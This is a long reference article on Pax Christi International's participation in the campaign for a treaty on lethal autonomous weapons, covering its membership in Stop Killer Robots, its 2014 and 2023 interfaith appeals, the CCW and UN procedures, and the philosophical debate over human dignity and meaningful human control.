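# Pax Christi International and the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

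## Pax Christi International, Stop Killer Robots and the UN talks

Pax Christi International is a Catholic peace movement with its secretariat in Brussels. It belongs to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action. UN diplomats usually call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners prefer "killer robots". States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. As of August 2026, binding international standards specific to autonomous weapons remained "virtually non-existent", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

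### The movement

Pax Christi began as a prayer campaign. Marthe Dortel-Claudot, a teacher who had joined the French Resistance, wanted French Catholics to pray for Germany. She founded the movement in Montauban on 13 March 1945, while the war in Europe was still going on. The town's bishop, Pierre Marie Théas, whom the Gestapo had arrested the year before, backed her. According to Pax Christi International's *Our History*, the prayer campaign widened to all nations in November 1946, a German section followed in 1948, and Pax Christi became an official international Catholic peace movement in 1952, under Pope Pius XII.

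Today Pax Christi International is closer to a federation than to a single organisation. Its *About Us* reports 120 member organisations in more than 50 countries. Some are national sections and local groups that use the Pax Christi name, and others are affiliates with their own names. Members can campaign and join coalitions independently, so a statement from Pax Christi USA, for example, is evidence of what American members think but only weak evidence about the international movement.

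Pax Christi International's co-presidents are Sister Teresia Wamuyu Wachira, a Kenyan scholar of peace studies, and Bishop Jose Colin Bagaforo of Kidapawan in the Philippines. Martha Inés Romero is secretary general. Its *Governance* lists sixteen members of the international board, including Marie-Noëlle Koyara, a former defence minister of the Central African Republic, and Martin Pilgram of Munich, whose work includes the ethics of new military technologies.

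Pax Christi International has held consultative status at the UN since 1979, which lets it attend meetings and submit statements but not vote. *Pax Christi International’s representation within international governmental organisations* (Lansu and Bordin, 2026) describes an early focus on disarmament and human rights that later broadened to nonviolence, ecology and development. This is an insider's account, since Giulia Bordin is the movement's advocacy officer. The movement's main representative in Geneva, where the CCW meets, is Jonathan Frerichs, and Mattia Tosato is an additional representative there.

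Pax Christi International took part in both 2024 sessions of the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, in March and August, and in the annual meeting of the treaty's parties that November, according to its slide set *Nuclear Weapons & Killer Robots* (2025). Autonomous weapons are a small part of its work, though. The disarmament chapter of its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) is mostly about nuclear weapons and mentions the CCW once, in a list of four treaties and frameworks that the movement supports.

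Pax Christi International does not speak for the Vatican. It describes itself as an "autonomous Catholic entity" in which laypeople, bishops and members of religious orders work as equals. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, takes part in the CCW as a state with its own seat and diplomats, and its objection could stop a decision, while Pax Christi International is only an observer. Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič spoke for the Holy See at the 2018 meeting of the parties, according to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018), and Archbishop Ettore Balestrero spoke for it at the expert group in 2024, according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024). The movement draws on papal teaching and often wants similar things to the Holy See.

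### The coalition

Representatives of seven NGOs set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. They came from Human Rights Watch, the British group Article 36, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences and the Dutch organisation IKV Pax Christi. Two more groups, one from Japan and one from the women's peace movement, had joined them on the steering committee by the time the campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013. At the launch, the campaign called on states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013).

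Several of the founders had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and they built the new coalition on the same model, with a small central committee and a wide membership. By the end of its first year of public campaigning, it had 48 member organisations in 23 countries. At the end of 2025 it had 301 in 76 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. It is now an independent Swiss association with a secretariat in Geneva. In 2025 it widened its work beyond autonomous weapons to include AI systems that help soldiers choose targets.

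An NGO applies to join Stop Killer Robots by filling in a short form, and membership is free. The staff check the application, and the steering committee approves or refuses it. The campaign's *Membership Procedures* (2021) requires members to endorse the goal of a treaty that both prohibits and regulates autonomous weapons so as to keep meaningful human control over force, and to commit to working for it. Members must also abide by a membership agreement and a code of conduct. The committee can expel a member that obstructs the campaign, damages its reputation or "fundamentally changes its position with respect to fully autonomous weapons". Members can resign at any time.

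These terms commit Pax Christi International to the coalition's goal, but they do not mean that it helped write everything the coalition publishes. When a campaigner reads out a Stop Killer Robots statement in Geneva, Pax Christi International probably shares the aim but may not have approved the wording.

The campaign's goal has also changed, so organisations that joined in its first years are now committed to a different demand from the one they signed up to. The 2018 terms of reference still called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and did not mention regulating other autonomous weapons (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018).

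### PAX and Pax Christi International

Some reference works, including Digital Watch's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, list Pax Christi International as a member of the coalition's steering committee. This is almost certainly a mix-up of names.

The organisation on the committee at the launch was IKV Pax Christi, of the Netherlands. A year later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) listed it as "PAX, formerly IKV Pax Christi". PAX also appears in the campaign's *Steering Committee members* (2018), in its annual report for 2025 and on its website. Pax Christi International is on none of these lists. The Digital Watch version places Pax Christi International between the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, where PAX would come in alphabetical order.

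PAX is indirectly related to Pax Christi International. Dutch Catholics founded a branch of Pax Christi in Utrecht in 1948. In 2006 that branch moved its peace programmes, staff and finances into a partnership with the IKV, a Dutch interchurch peace council, and in 2014 the joint organisation took the name PAX. The Dutch association, Pax Christi Netherlands, still exists, and its member council oversees PAX together with the IKV's board. According to PAX, this association, rather than PAX itself, is a section of Pax Christi International.

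PAX and Pax Christi International do work together. In November 2014 PAX released an interfaith declaration against autonomous weapons "in cooperation with Pax Christi International", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Substantive Talks on Killer Robots Must Continue* (2014). That wording implies that they are separate organisations. They also have different roles in the campaign. PAX has helped run the coalition from the start, while Pax Christi International is an ordinary member. PAX staff sometimes speak for the whole campaign in Geneva, as Roos Boer did in the session covered by PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death*.

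It is less clear when Pax Christi International joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign. It was not a founding member, and the earliest dated text to describe it as a member is Pax Christi USA's *Time to move from talk to action on killer robots* (2015), from April of that year. It must have joined in the two and a half years before that. Pax Christi International's *“Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) again describes the movement as part of the campaign.

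The archived text of the coalition's online member list is too incomplete to show whether Pax Christi International is still a member. It omits Pax Christi International, but it also omits PAX and Amnesty International, which both sit on the steering committee, and several countries have a heading with no organisations under it. One local group, Pax Christi Northern California, is listed as a member in its own right. The international movement probably remains a member, since it still argued for new law and for human control in its 2025 slides and has given no public sign of leaving.

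### Autonomous weapons and human control

At the 2013 launch, the roboticist Noel Sharkey described these weapons as computer-directed systems that, once launched, find and attack targets with no further human involvement. He distinguished them from the self-willed machines of the *Terminator* films. The definition also excludes ordinary armed drones, because a remote pilot chooses their targets. Most states at the CCW agreed that year to leave remotely controlled aircraft out of the discussion.

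An armed sentry post on a border illustrates the distinction. If its camera and heat sensor detect a moving figure and the post sends the picture to a soldier, who decides whether to fire, a human has selected the target. If the gun fires by itself whenever the sensor reading matches a stored pattern, the post is an autonomous weapons system, even though a soldier switched it on that morning. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in 2014 that South Korea and Israel were already deploying armed robot border guards, with a human still "in or on" the decision-making loop.

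Campaigners want autonomous guns to be under meaningful human control, which requires that people understand, limit and be able to stop a weapon's use of force, not merely switch it on. A soldier has a good deal of control if they know what the sensor tends to mistake for an intruder, confine the gun to a fenced strip closed to civilians, run it for an hour, and watch with enough time to shut it off. The soldier would have hardly any control with only two seconds to veto each shot and nothing to go on except the software's verdict, even though there would still be a human on the loop.

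Campaigners have known from the start that the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" needs explaining. Laura Boillot of Article 36 said in 2014 that a promise of human control was not enough, and that countries needed policies explaining what it consisted of. In its 2025 slides, Pax Christi International calls meaningful human control the "key question" and applies it to two functions, the selection of targets and the attack itself. It calls autonomous weapons without such control "killer robots", a narrower use of the phrase than is often found among campaigners. States have no agreed definition either, as Stop Killer Robots acknowledged in its report for 2025, after more than a decade of talks.

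### How the CCW and the General Assembly decide

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty. Its rules about particular weapons are in attached protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. The convention has five protocols, so one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol, which banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in the field.

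States must agree to negotiate a protocol before negotiations can start. The talks began with informal meetings of experts. Since 2017 they have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name consists of state delegations, with NGOs and others observing. The group discusses and drafts within a mandate set by the parties to the treaty, and it is much easier to get a mandate to discuss a weapon than one to negotiate rules for it. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. One is due in November 2026.

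The parties decide each step by consensus, so a decision passes only if no state objects. In November 2013 the French ambassador chairing the annual meeting proposed a modest first mandate for four days of expert talks the following year. Almost every delegation that responded supported it and none opposed it, but campaigners could not be sure of the result until the gavel fell, because any state could still object. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* describes "applause and a collective sigh of relief" when the decision passed.

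Under the consensus rule, a reluctant state can block progress by continuing to object, without winning the argument or finding allies. Pax Christi International wrote in 2023 that Russia had "once again" taken the lead in blocking progress in the expert group. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), published on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, makes the harsher charge that the states building autonomous weapons have used the rule for over a decade to prevent negotiations. Both criticisms come from supporters of a treaty, but nobody disputes that the rule allows states to block progress this way.

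In the UN General Assembly in New York, by contrast, each member state has one vote and none has a veto, so a resolution can pass over the objections of the largest military powers. In December 2025, 164 countries voted for resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons, the third such resolution in three years. But General Assembly resolutions are recommendations and do not legally bind any state, even those that voted for them. Resolution 80/57 asked the parties to the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which returned the matter to Geneva, where decisions require consensus.

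Besides making recommendations, the Assembly can convene a conference that negotiates a treaty and adopts it by vote, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Pax Christi International campaigned for that treaty, and according to its slides, 123 countries voted to open the negotiations. But states that dislike the result can stay out, and every nuclear-armed state has. Even among the 60 countries where Pax Christi has members, it counted 40 that had not signed or ratified the treaty.

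So far the Assembly has discussed autonomous weapons but has not started negotiating a treaty. In May 2025 it held its first meeting devoted to the subject, informal consultations in New York attended by 96 states. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes 2025 as a year in which the discussion expanded from Geneva to New York. Negotiating a treaty would still need a separate decision, by consensus in Geneva or by a vote in New York.

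## What Pax Christi International has said and signed

Pax Christi International signed two appeals about autonomous weapons, in 2014 and 2023, and wrote neither alone. The rest of its public record consists only of an essay by a board member, an interview with its disarmament representative, a news item, a set of slides and an article on AI governance. Several other texts that look like its work came from the coalition or from local Pax Christi groups.

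### The 2014 declaration

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva on 13 and 14 November 2014 to decide whether to continue their talks on autonomous weapons. On the first day, PAX and Pax Christi International launched an interfaith declaration that already had more than 70 signatories, including Archbishop Desmond Tutu. PAX (2014) described the declaration as its own initiative, carried out in cooperation with Pax Christi International. PAX also handled the practical work, and questions about signing went to one of its employees. Pax Christi International was therefore a co-sponsor and probably not the main author.

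The *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* makes three objections. First, the signatories argued that these weapons will be unable to tell combatants from civilians or to understand human intentions, and so will endanger civilians and undermine international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Second, they argued that nobody will be held accountable when such a weapon kills a civilian, because a robot feels no guilt and cannot go to prison, and the law cannot hold the programmer, manufacturer or commander responsible either. Third, they argued that leaders will go to war more readily if machines take the risks in place of their own soldiers.

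All three objections rest on claims about how machines, courts and politicians will behave, and some of those claims could turn out to be wrong. For example, a more accurate weapon would weaken the objection about civilians. The signatories also objected in the opening paragraph that robotic warfare is "an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life". This objection does not depend on how well the weapons perform, but they did not develop it. The rest of the document has surprisingly little religious content and cites no scripture or church teaching.

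The signatories called on governments to join the international debate and work towards a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. They proposed no exceptions and no category of weapons that states could keep under rules. They also wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, which was a large part of the case for acting quickly. States had banned landmines and cluster munitions only after seeing what they did to people, but could ban autonomous weapons before they caused such harm. José Henríquez, then secretary general of Pax Christi International, said at the launch that "a pre-emptive ban is necessary before the process is irreversible."

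More people signed over the following months. The World Council of Churches, a worldwide fellowship of mostly Protestant and Orthodox churches, asked religious leaders to sign before the next Geneva talks. Its spokesman on the issue was Jonathan Frerichs, who later became Pax Christi International's representative in Geneva. PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists just over a hundred individuals and about thirty organisations that had signed by 12 May 2015.

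Pax Christi International had clearly sought signatures from its own network. Its co-presidents at the time, Marie Dennis and Bishop Kevin Dowling, both signed, as did two former presidents and the bishops who led its British, Irish, Italian and French sections. The list also has an entry for "17 Pax Christi National Sections", without naming them, and a separate one for PAX. Most of the signatories were Christian, but they also included a rabbi from The Hague, a Buddhist monk in Geneva and the head of a Muslim foundation in London. One of the Christians was a member of the Russian Orthodox Church's Moscow Patriarchate.

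### 2015 to 2021

The coalition issued a statement on 13 April 2015, as the second round of expert talks opened in Geneva, demanding that states start drafting a law to ban the weapons pre-emptively. Pax Christi USA (2015) republished part of it a week later and filed it under "Pax Christi International", so it is easy to mistake for the movement's own statement. Jody Williams, the Nobel peace laureate who spoke for the campaign, objected to machines taking human life "on the battlefield or in policing", which extended the argument beyond war.

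The coalition was also more careful than the interfaith signatories in describing existing weapons. It acknowledged that the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom were using autonomous weapons "with various degrees of human control". It feared that the trend would lead to machines that needed no human at all.

Pax Christi USA's page for the campaign has only two items, the 2015 statement and an essay from March 2021.

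According to Ekklesia (2021), Pax Christi Northern California, the World Council of Churches and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, issued "A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity" in February 2021, shortly before that essay. Pax Christi International was not one of the issuers. The three organisations called for a firm rejection of fully autonomous weapons and asked states to preserve meaningful human control over force. They also warned, as the 2014 signatories had not, that machine learning tends to repeat the biases in its data, at the expense of vulnerable groups, and that governments could use the weapons for policing and border control as well as in war.

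The March 2021 essay, by Paul Lansu, a member of Pax Christi International's board and previously its senior policy officer, was mostly about drones (Lansu, 2021). He argued that because drones put no pilots at risk, governments will use force more often and targeted killing will spread. He thought it was impossible to stop drone technology from spreading, and tentatively suggested an international mechanism with rules on how countries sell and use drones.

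Lansu's comments on autonomous weapons were brief and not very precise. He wrote that several countries were already "producing (and using) killer robots or fully autonomous weapons", contradicting what he had signed in 2014, but he named no country or weapon. His next example, of operators in offices directing robots on the other side of the world, was of remote control, which the coalition's definition excludes. He described the coalition's aim as a ban on fully autonomous weapons and did not set out a separate position for Pax Christi International. The essay shows what worried a senior figure in the movement, but it is poor evidence of policy.

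Frerichs was clearer that summer. The expert group met in Geneva in early August 2021, and later that month Dennis Sadowski's *Push to ban ‘killer robots’ gets a boost from the Vatican* (2021) reported how Catholic groups saw the talks. Frerichs told him that life and death decisions "cannot be outsourced to a machine" and that the Holy See had put this as well as anybody. He wanted the talks to end in a law and compared the effort to the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty. His reason was moral and did not depend on how accurate the weapons might become. He did not say in the interview whether the law should ban every autonomous weapon or only some.

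### The 2023 interfaith statement

The second appeal came out of a meeting in Costa Rica, where civil society organisations and individuals of several faiths formed a group to campaign together. They published their statement in May 2023, during that year's second session of the expert group in Geneva. The text on the World Council of Churches' website has fifteen endorsers. They include Pax Christi International, Pax Christi Aotearoa New Zealand, Soka Gakkai International and the World Council of Churches, but not PAX.

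The interfaith coalition was narrower and much less impressive than the one Tutu joined in 2014. The list has fifteen organisations, six of them from New Zealand, and no archbishops or patriarchs. Pax Christi International described the endorsers in its news item as Christian, Buddhist and Muslim, and Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) repeats that description. But no endorser has a recognisably Muslim name, and two are national branches of Stop Killer Robots, which is not a religious body. Some of the others may well have Muslim staff or members.

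The reasoning had also shifted to centre on human dignity, which the 2014 signatories had dealt with in one sentence. The endorsers wrote that "digital dehumanisation", the campaign's term for reducing people to data that a machine then uses to act against them, is repulsive to anyone who believes in human dignity. They added that a machine will never feel empathy, compassion or love, and that many AI scientists agree machines will never be conscious, although this is contested. The accountability gap and the ease of going to war, two of the three objections from 2014, no longer appeared as separate arguments.

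Part of the 2023 statement's wording probably came from the Californian group and its partners. The phrase "inalienable dignity of the human person and the inestimable worth of human life" is in both the 2021 plea and the 2023 statement, and two of the plea's three issuers also endorsed the 2023 text.

The endorsers asked all UN member states to use regulation to protect meaningful human control over "weapons with limited autonomy", and to enact a global ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can use with meaningful human control. They did not say where the negotiations should take place, though they complained that ten years of work at the CCW had brought little practical progress.

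Pax Christi International's news item about the statement opens with the ban and mentions regulation only further down. The movement counted 90 states in favour of binding rules and blamed the deadlock on Russia and on "a few states with the biggest militaries". It also quoted the coalition's harsher verdict that a handful of highly militarised states did not intend to make progress.

The item gives the dates of the expert meeting as 12–19 May, probably a mistake for 15–19 May. The 12th was a Friday, and the item describes the expert group's sessions that year as "week-long".

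### How the demand changed

The 2014 signatories wanted to ban every weapon that could select and engage targets without human intervention, while the 2023 endorsers wanted to ban some of those weapons and regulate others.

A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles selects and engages targets without a human, so the 2014 demand, read literally, would ban it. The 2023 demand would probably allow it, subject to rules, because the gun fires at missiles and the crew can limit when and where it operates. Both demands would ban the border sentry gun that fires at anyone who matches its stored pattern. The 2023 demand would ban it even if the soldier in charge had good control over it, because it targets people.

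A drone that circles over a battlefield looking for tanks is a harder case. The 2014 signatories would have banned it. Whether the 2023 endorsers would ban it depends on whether its operators can limit it to a particular area and time and call it off. It also depends on whether attacking a tank with a crew inside counts as targeting people, which the endorsers did not say. They did not define "limited autonomy" either, so it is unclear how they would treat a highly autonomous weapon that attacks only objects and stays under good control.

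The missile-defence gun also reveals a weakness in the 2014 text, whose definition of a fully autonomous weapon did not exclude simple defensive systems. According to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), several states told the UN that such systems had been in service for decades without legal controversy and argued that they should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. If such systems do count, the signatories were wrong to write that no fully autonomous weapon existed, though they presumably had something more sophisticated in mind. The 2023 demand is much better suited to these systems.

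The newer demand would allow some weapons that the 2014 signatories wanted to ban, but it would impose rules on weapons with only limited autonomy, which the earlier demand did not cover. It no longer assumes the weapons are absent from the battlefield. By 2023 the endorsers were writing that weapons "with more and more autonomy" were already killing people, so a purely pre-emptive ban had lost much of its purpose.

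By 2021, about two years before the interfaith statement, the coalition had already moved from seeking a simple ban to seeking a treaty that both prohibits and regulates. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* calls this combination a "two-tiered approach". Lansu's March 2021 description of the coalition's aim was therefore either out of date or written shortly before the change.

By early 2023 many governments were using the same language. In February, nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Human Rights Watch (2023), a founding member of the coalition, welcomed the communiqué at the expert group's March meeting and asked for a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control.

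Pax Christi International appears to have followed the coalition in moving from a total ban to a partial one. It has published no known explanation for the change, and nothing suggests that it pushed for or resisted it inside the coalition. It may have accepted the new policy as a condition of membership. Its reasons matter because anyone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill needs to explain why some autonomous weapons are acceptable. The rule against targeting people partly answers that question.

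### Submissions and statements since 2023

In early 2024, at the General Assembly's request, the UN Secretary-General invited governments and civil society to submit their views on autonomous weapons. The UN published 28 civil society replies, some of them joint. PAX and Stop Killer Robots each sent one. Four endorsers of the 2023 interfaith statement also replied: the InterAgency Institute, the Sustainable Peace and Development Organization, and two New Zealand groups that replied together. The UN published no reply from Pax Christi International, the World Council of Churches or Soka Gakkai International. The replies it published from states do not include one from the Holy See.

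Pax Christi International could still have replied late. The printed report covers only replies that arrived by 25 May 2024, and the UN's disarmament office was to post later ones on its website. The movement attended both expert sessions that year, so it knew about the process. If it did not reply, it missed an easy opportunity to put its position on the UN record separately from the coalition's.

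Pax Christi International also did not sign the largest civil society appeal of 2026. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* carries the signatures of 137 organisations and 165 individuals, many of whom work for Google and other technology companies. The signatories released it on 15 June, the first day of informal UN exchanges in Geneva on military AI, according to Independent Catholic News' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*. They include Pax Christi Ireland, Stop Killer Robots and six of the fifteen endorsers of the 2023 text.

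That appeal went well beyond autonomous weapons. The signatories wanted states to stop using AI tools in military targeting, even where a human makes the final decision, and wanted companies to stop supplying those tools. An organisation could support a treaty on autonomous weapons and still think this went too far. PAX, which has campaigned on autonomous weapons for longer than almost any other organisation, did not sign either, so the absence of Pax Christi International is weak evidence of its views.

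A few weeks later, the movement published an article of its own, *Governing AI in Geneva*. Mattia Tosato, Pax Christi International's additional representative in Geneva, had attended two UN meetings on AI there from 6 to 10 July 2026. The article is mainly about civilian AI, but it connects the subject to military AI. In both, according to the article, the question is whether people still take responsibility for a decision or have handed it, without noticing, to the software that prepared it. This applies to software that allocates food aid as much as to software that selects a military target.

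The article mentions the UN Secretary-General's renewed call for action on autonomous weapons but does not call for a treaty. It includes the sentence "What is missing is not another framework", which opponents of a treaty could quote. It recommends better coordination of existing instruments, including Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal. In the 2021 news report that quoted Frerichs, Robert Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general, cited the same rule to argue that the world did not need a new treaty.

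Pax Christi International probably did not mean to abandon its demand. The sentence is about AI governance in general, and the article also warns that waiting until after the harm to write rules "would be catastrophic". The organization's slides from the previous year argued for new law on autonomous weapons. But the wording was careless for a member of a coalition that exists to get a new treaty, especially four months before the CCW's review conference.

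That conference ended in November 2026 without a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) published a statement of regret on 20 November. No statement by Pax Christi International about the conference has been found, from before or after it. The movement had been more visible that spring at the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. It sent a delegation of three to New York and afterwards published *Growing concerns after the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), on the failure of those talks.

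## The argument from human dignity and human control, and its critics

The endorsers of the 2023 interfaith statement put human dignity at the centre of their case, but they asserted the point more than they argued for it. Spelled out, the argument probably runs like this:

1. Every person has a worth that nobody can take away, and enemy soldiers have it too.
2. Whoever decides to kill a person must at least recognise that worth.
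3. A machine cannot recognise it, because a machine only matches sensor readings against a pattern.
4. So no machine may make the decision to kill a person.

A speaker for Stop Killer Robots said at the UN in New York on 12 May 2025 that an autonomous weapon senses a person as "a collection of data points" and that no algorithm can recognise a human as a human being (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

Most of the philosophical disagreement is about whether a killer has to recognise the victim's worth. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions until 2016, gave one of the fullest defences of the view that a killer must do so in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). He argued that a decision to kill has to be about a particular person in particular circumstances, but someone who programs or switches on an autonomous weapon is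 deciding in advance, about hypothetical people. Heyns compared this to a mandatory death penalty, which many lawyers think violates the right to life even where execution is legal, because no judge considers whether the particular defendant should die.

The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion through an argument about military authority. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), he argued that commanders can delegate the power to kill only to someone who can bear responsibility for using it, which a machine can't do. He therefore wanted a human to review every use of lethal force, even if the machine was "measurably better than human performance".

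*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends that campaigners put the dignity argument first, because it would still apply if the other problems with these weapons were solved. Suppose an autonomous rifle never hit a civilian, never misread a surrender and had no bias in its data, and a new law made its commander answerable for every shot. The arguments from error, bias and missing accountability would fail, but the dignity argument would not, because the rifle would not recognise the soldiers it shot as people. An argument from civilian harm can be answered with "technological fixes", and it implies that autonomous weapons are acceptable as long as they kill only combatants.

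The dignity argument depends on technology in one respect, because it would no longer exclude machines if they could one day recognise human worth. The philosopher Daniel Lim sees no convincing theoretical reason why machines could not have emotions (*Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, 2019).

### Papal and Holy See teaching

On 14 June 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). In the text of the speech published by Share Radio, he asked states to start by committing to greater human control and eventually to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons. He said human dignity depends on people keeping proper control over the choices made by AI programs.

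Archbishop Balestrero developed this argument in Geneva on 26 August 2024, when he spoke for the Holy See at the expert group. He argued that software can choose, in the sense of producing one output rather than another, but that only a person can decide, because deciding involves weighing values and duties. Francis's sentence is stricter than it looks under this distinction, because it forbids the machine even to choose. Balestrero also asked for a legally binding agreement and a moratorium, according to *Holy See: Technology should better human life, not take it* (2024), from the bishops' conference of England and Wales.

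The Holy See has also made arguments that don't rest on dignity. In a 2018 statement that Lim quotes, its diplomats objected that an autonomous system has no intentions, and that weapons which hide the person responsible are unacceptable. The objection is partly about accountability, and better liability law might partly answer it.

Pope Leo XIV went into more detail in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, presented on 25 May 2026. He ruled out leaving a decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", according to Human Rights Watch. He required a clear chain of responsibility leading to a human being and, as USCCB summarises the text, a shared international framework to curb the arms race. The word "opaque" may extend the teaching beyond autonomous weapons. An officer who approves a target because software recommends it, without understanding the reason for the recommendation,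 has arguably delegated the decision too. Mattia Tosato raised a similar concern for Pax Christi International that July.

Leo, who did not argue as a pacifist, held that leaving decisions about force to machines undermines the basis on which any war could be justified, and that Catholics must rethink the just-war tradition, according to Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit in training who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria. Owuamanam's own view is that taking a life "requires a conscience", however accurate the machine is. The papal texts give Catholics a strong reason to accept the argument, but governments that do not accept the Pope's authority will want to know whether it is sound on its own.

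### Is the victim wronged any more?

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher made the simplest objection, in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016). He wrote that for people under attack from a bomber, it is "a matter of indifference" whether a pilot or a program releases the bomb (quoted in Lim). *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* raises the possibility that precise weapons might even be better for dignity, since they could spare people the slow and degrading deaths that cruder weapons cause.

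Sparrow (2016) has a good reply in *Robots and Respect*. Mutilating a dead enemy causes the victim no suffering, yet most people regard it as a war crime because it expresses contempt for the person's humanity. So it is possible to wrong people without making anything worse from their point of view.

It is hard to show that autonomous weapons fail to respect the people they kill in a way that other weapons do not. Sparrow conceded that a landmine kills whoever steps on it, and that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know whom she will kill. If she can still respect those people, it isn't obvious why she couldn't when launching an autonomous weapon. Sparrow appealed instead to convention, arguing that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on what people believe, and that most people are repelled by the idea of a robot being allowed to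 kill.

But conventions change, and people may get used to these weapons. As Sparrow noticed, the comparison with mines may also work in the other direction, by making people less comfortable with mines. The coalition would have little reason to object to that, since its founders included veterans of the campaign to ban mines.

Lim instead compared autonomous weapons with real soldiers. In July 2007 the gunner of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq killed eleven unarmed people after mistaking a journalist's camera for a gun. Soldiers who are frightened or enraged, or have half a second to react, rarely think about the worth of the person in front of them. If a killer must recognise the victim's worth, much ordinary combat fails the test too. If the killer only needs to be capable of recognising it, soldiers pass and machines fail, but it is unclear what the victim gains from a capacity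 that nobody used.

Heyns's best answer is that people sometimes do choose to spare an enemy. In December 1943 Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot, came upon a crippled Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, though shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal. The law of war allowed him to fire, and a weapon programmed to use all the force the law allows would have fired. Designers could program a weapon to hold back, but only in situations they had thought of beforehand. Heyns admitted that most people under attack have no real chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, but he thought it mattered that the chance was not zero.

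The dignity argument also has a practical oddity, which the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker described in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). Armed forces will probably prefer drones that can switch between remote control and autonomous operation. When such a drone kills someone, only the operator will know whether a machine violated the victim's dignity. Baker accepted that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as with a peeping Tom who is never caught. But he thought such a wrong was an uncomfortably intangible basis for the law of war, which exists mainly to reduce physical suffering.

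### Fewer civilian deaths

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could behave better in battle than soldiers. Arkin wrote that the machines would never be perfect, but that the pace and stress of modern war make widespread compliance with the law unrealistic for human beings. A robot also doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself. Arkin said he was "not averse to a ban" if the technology failed to reduce civilian casualties.

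Asaro replied that if a program can tell civilians from combatants better than any human, it should advise a soldier, who would still make the decision. This loses little in a slow, planned attack. It works much less well when the enemy jams the radio link or there is no time to consult anyone, which are probably the situations in which armed forces most want autonomy.

Sparrow objected to the comparison itself, arguing that an army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. That is true, but the lower rate would still spare one civilian for every ten combatants killed.

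Heyns accepted that a ban might cost lives and defended it anyway, much as human rights lawyers reject torture even where it might save lives. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, partly because it violated the passengers' dignity. Heyns also doubted that the choice was simply between soldiers' dignity and civilians' lives, since machines would still make mistakes and perhaps nobody would be held accountable for them.

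The airliner comparison is weaker than it seems because the passengers were innocent, whereas the person whose dignity is at stake in an autonomous attack is often a soldier whom the other side may lawfully kill by other means. The civilians who would die if armies gave up a more accurate weapon also have dignity. If Arkin proved right by a wide margin, this would be the hardest objection for Pax Christi International to answer.

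### Is "dignity" too vague?

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, complained that opponents of autonomous weapons use dignity as "a conversation stopper of sorts". In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a personal contribution to the Red Cross's law blog, she considered two accounts of dignity. If it rests on our ability to make our own choices, as in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, every weapon that kills us violates it. If it is a kind of high rank, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but so would being killed by a virus. She advised leaving the word out until people agreed on what it meant.

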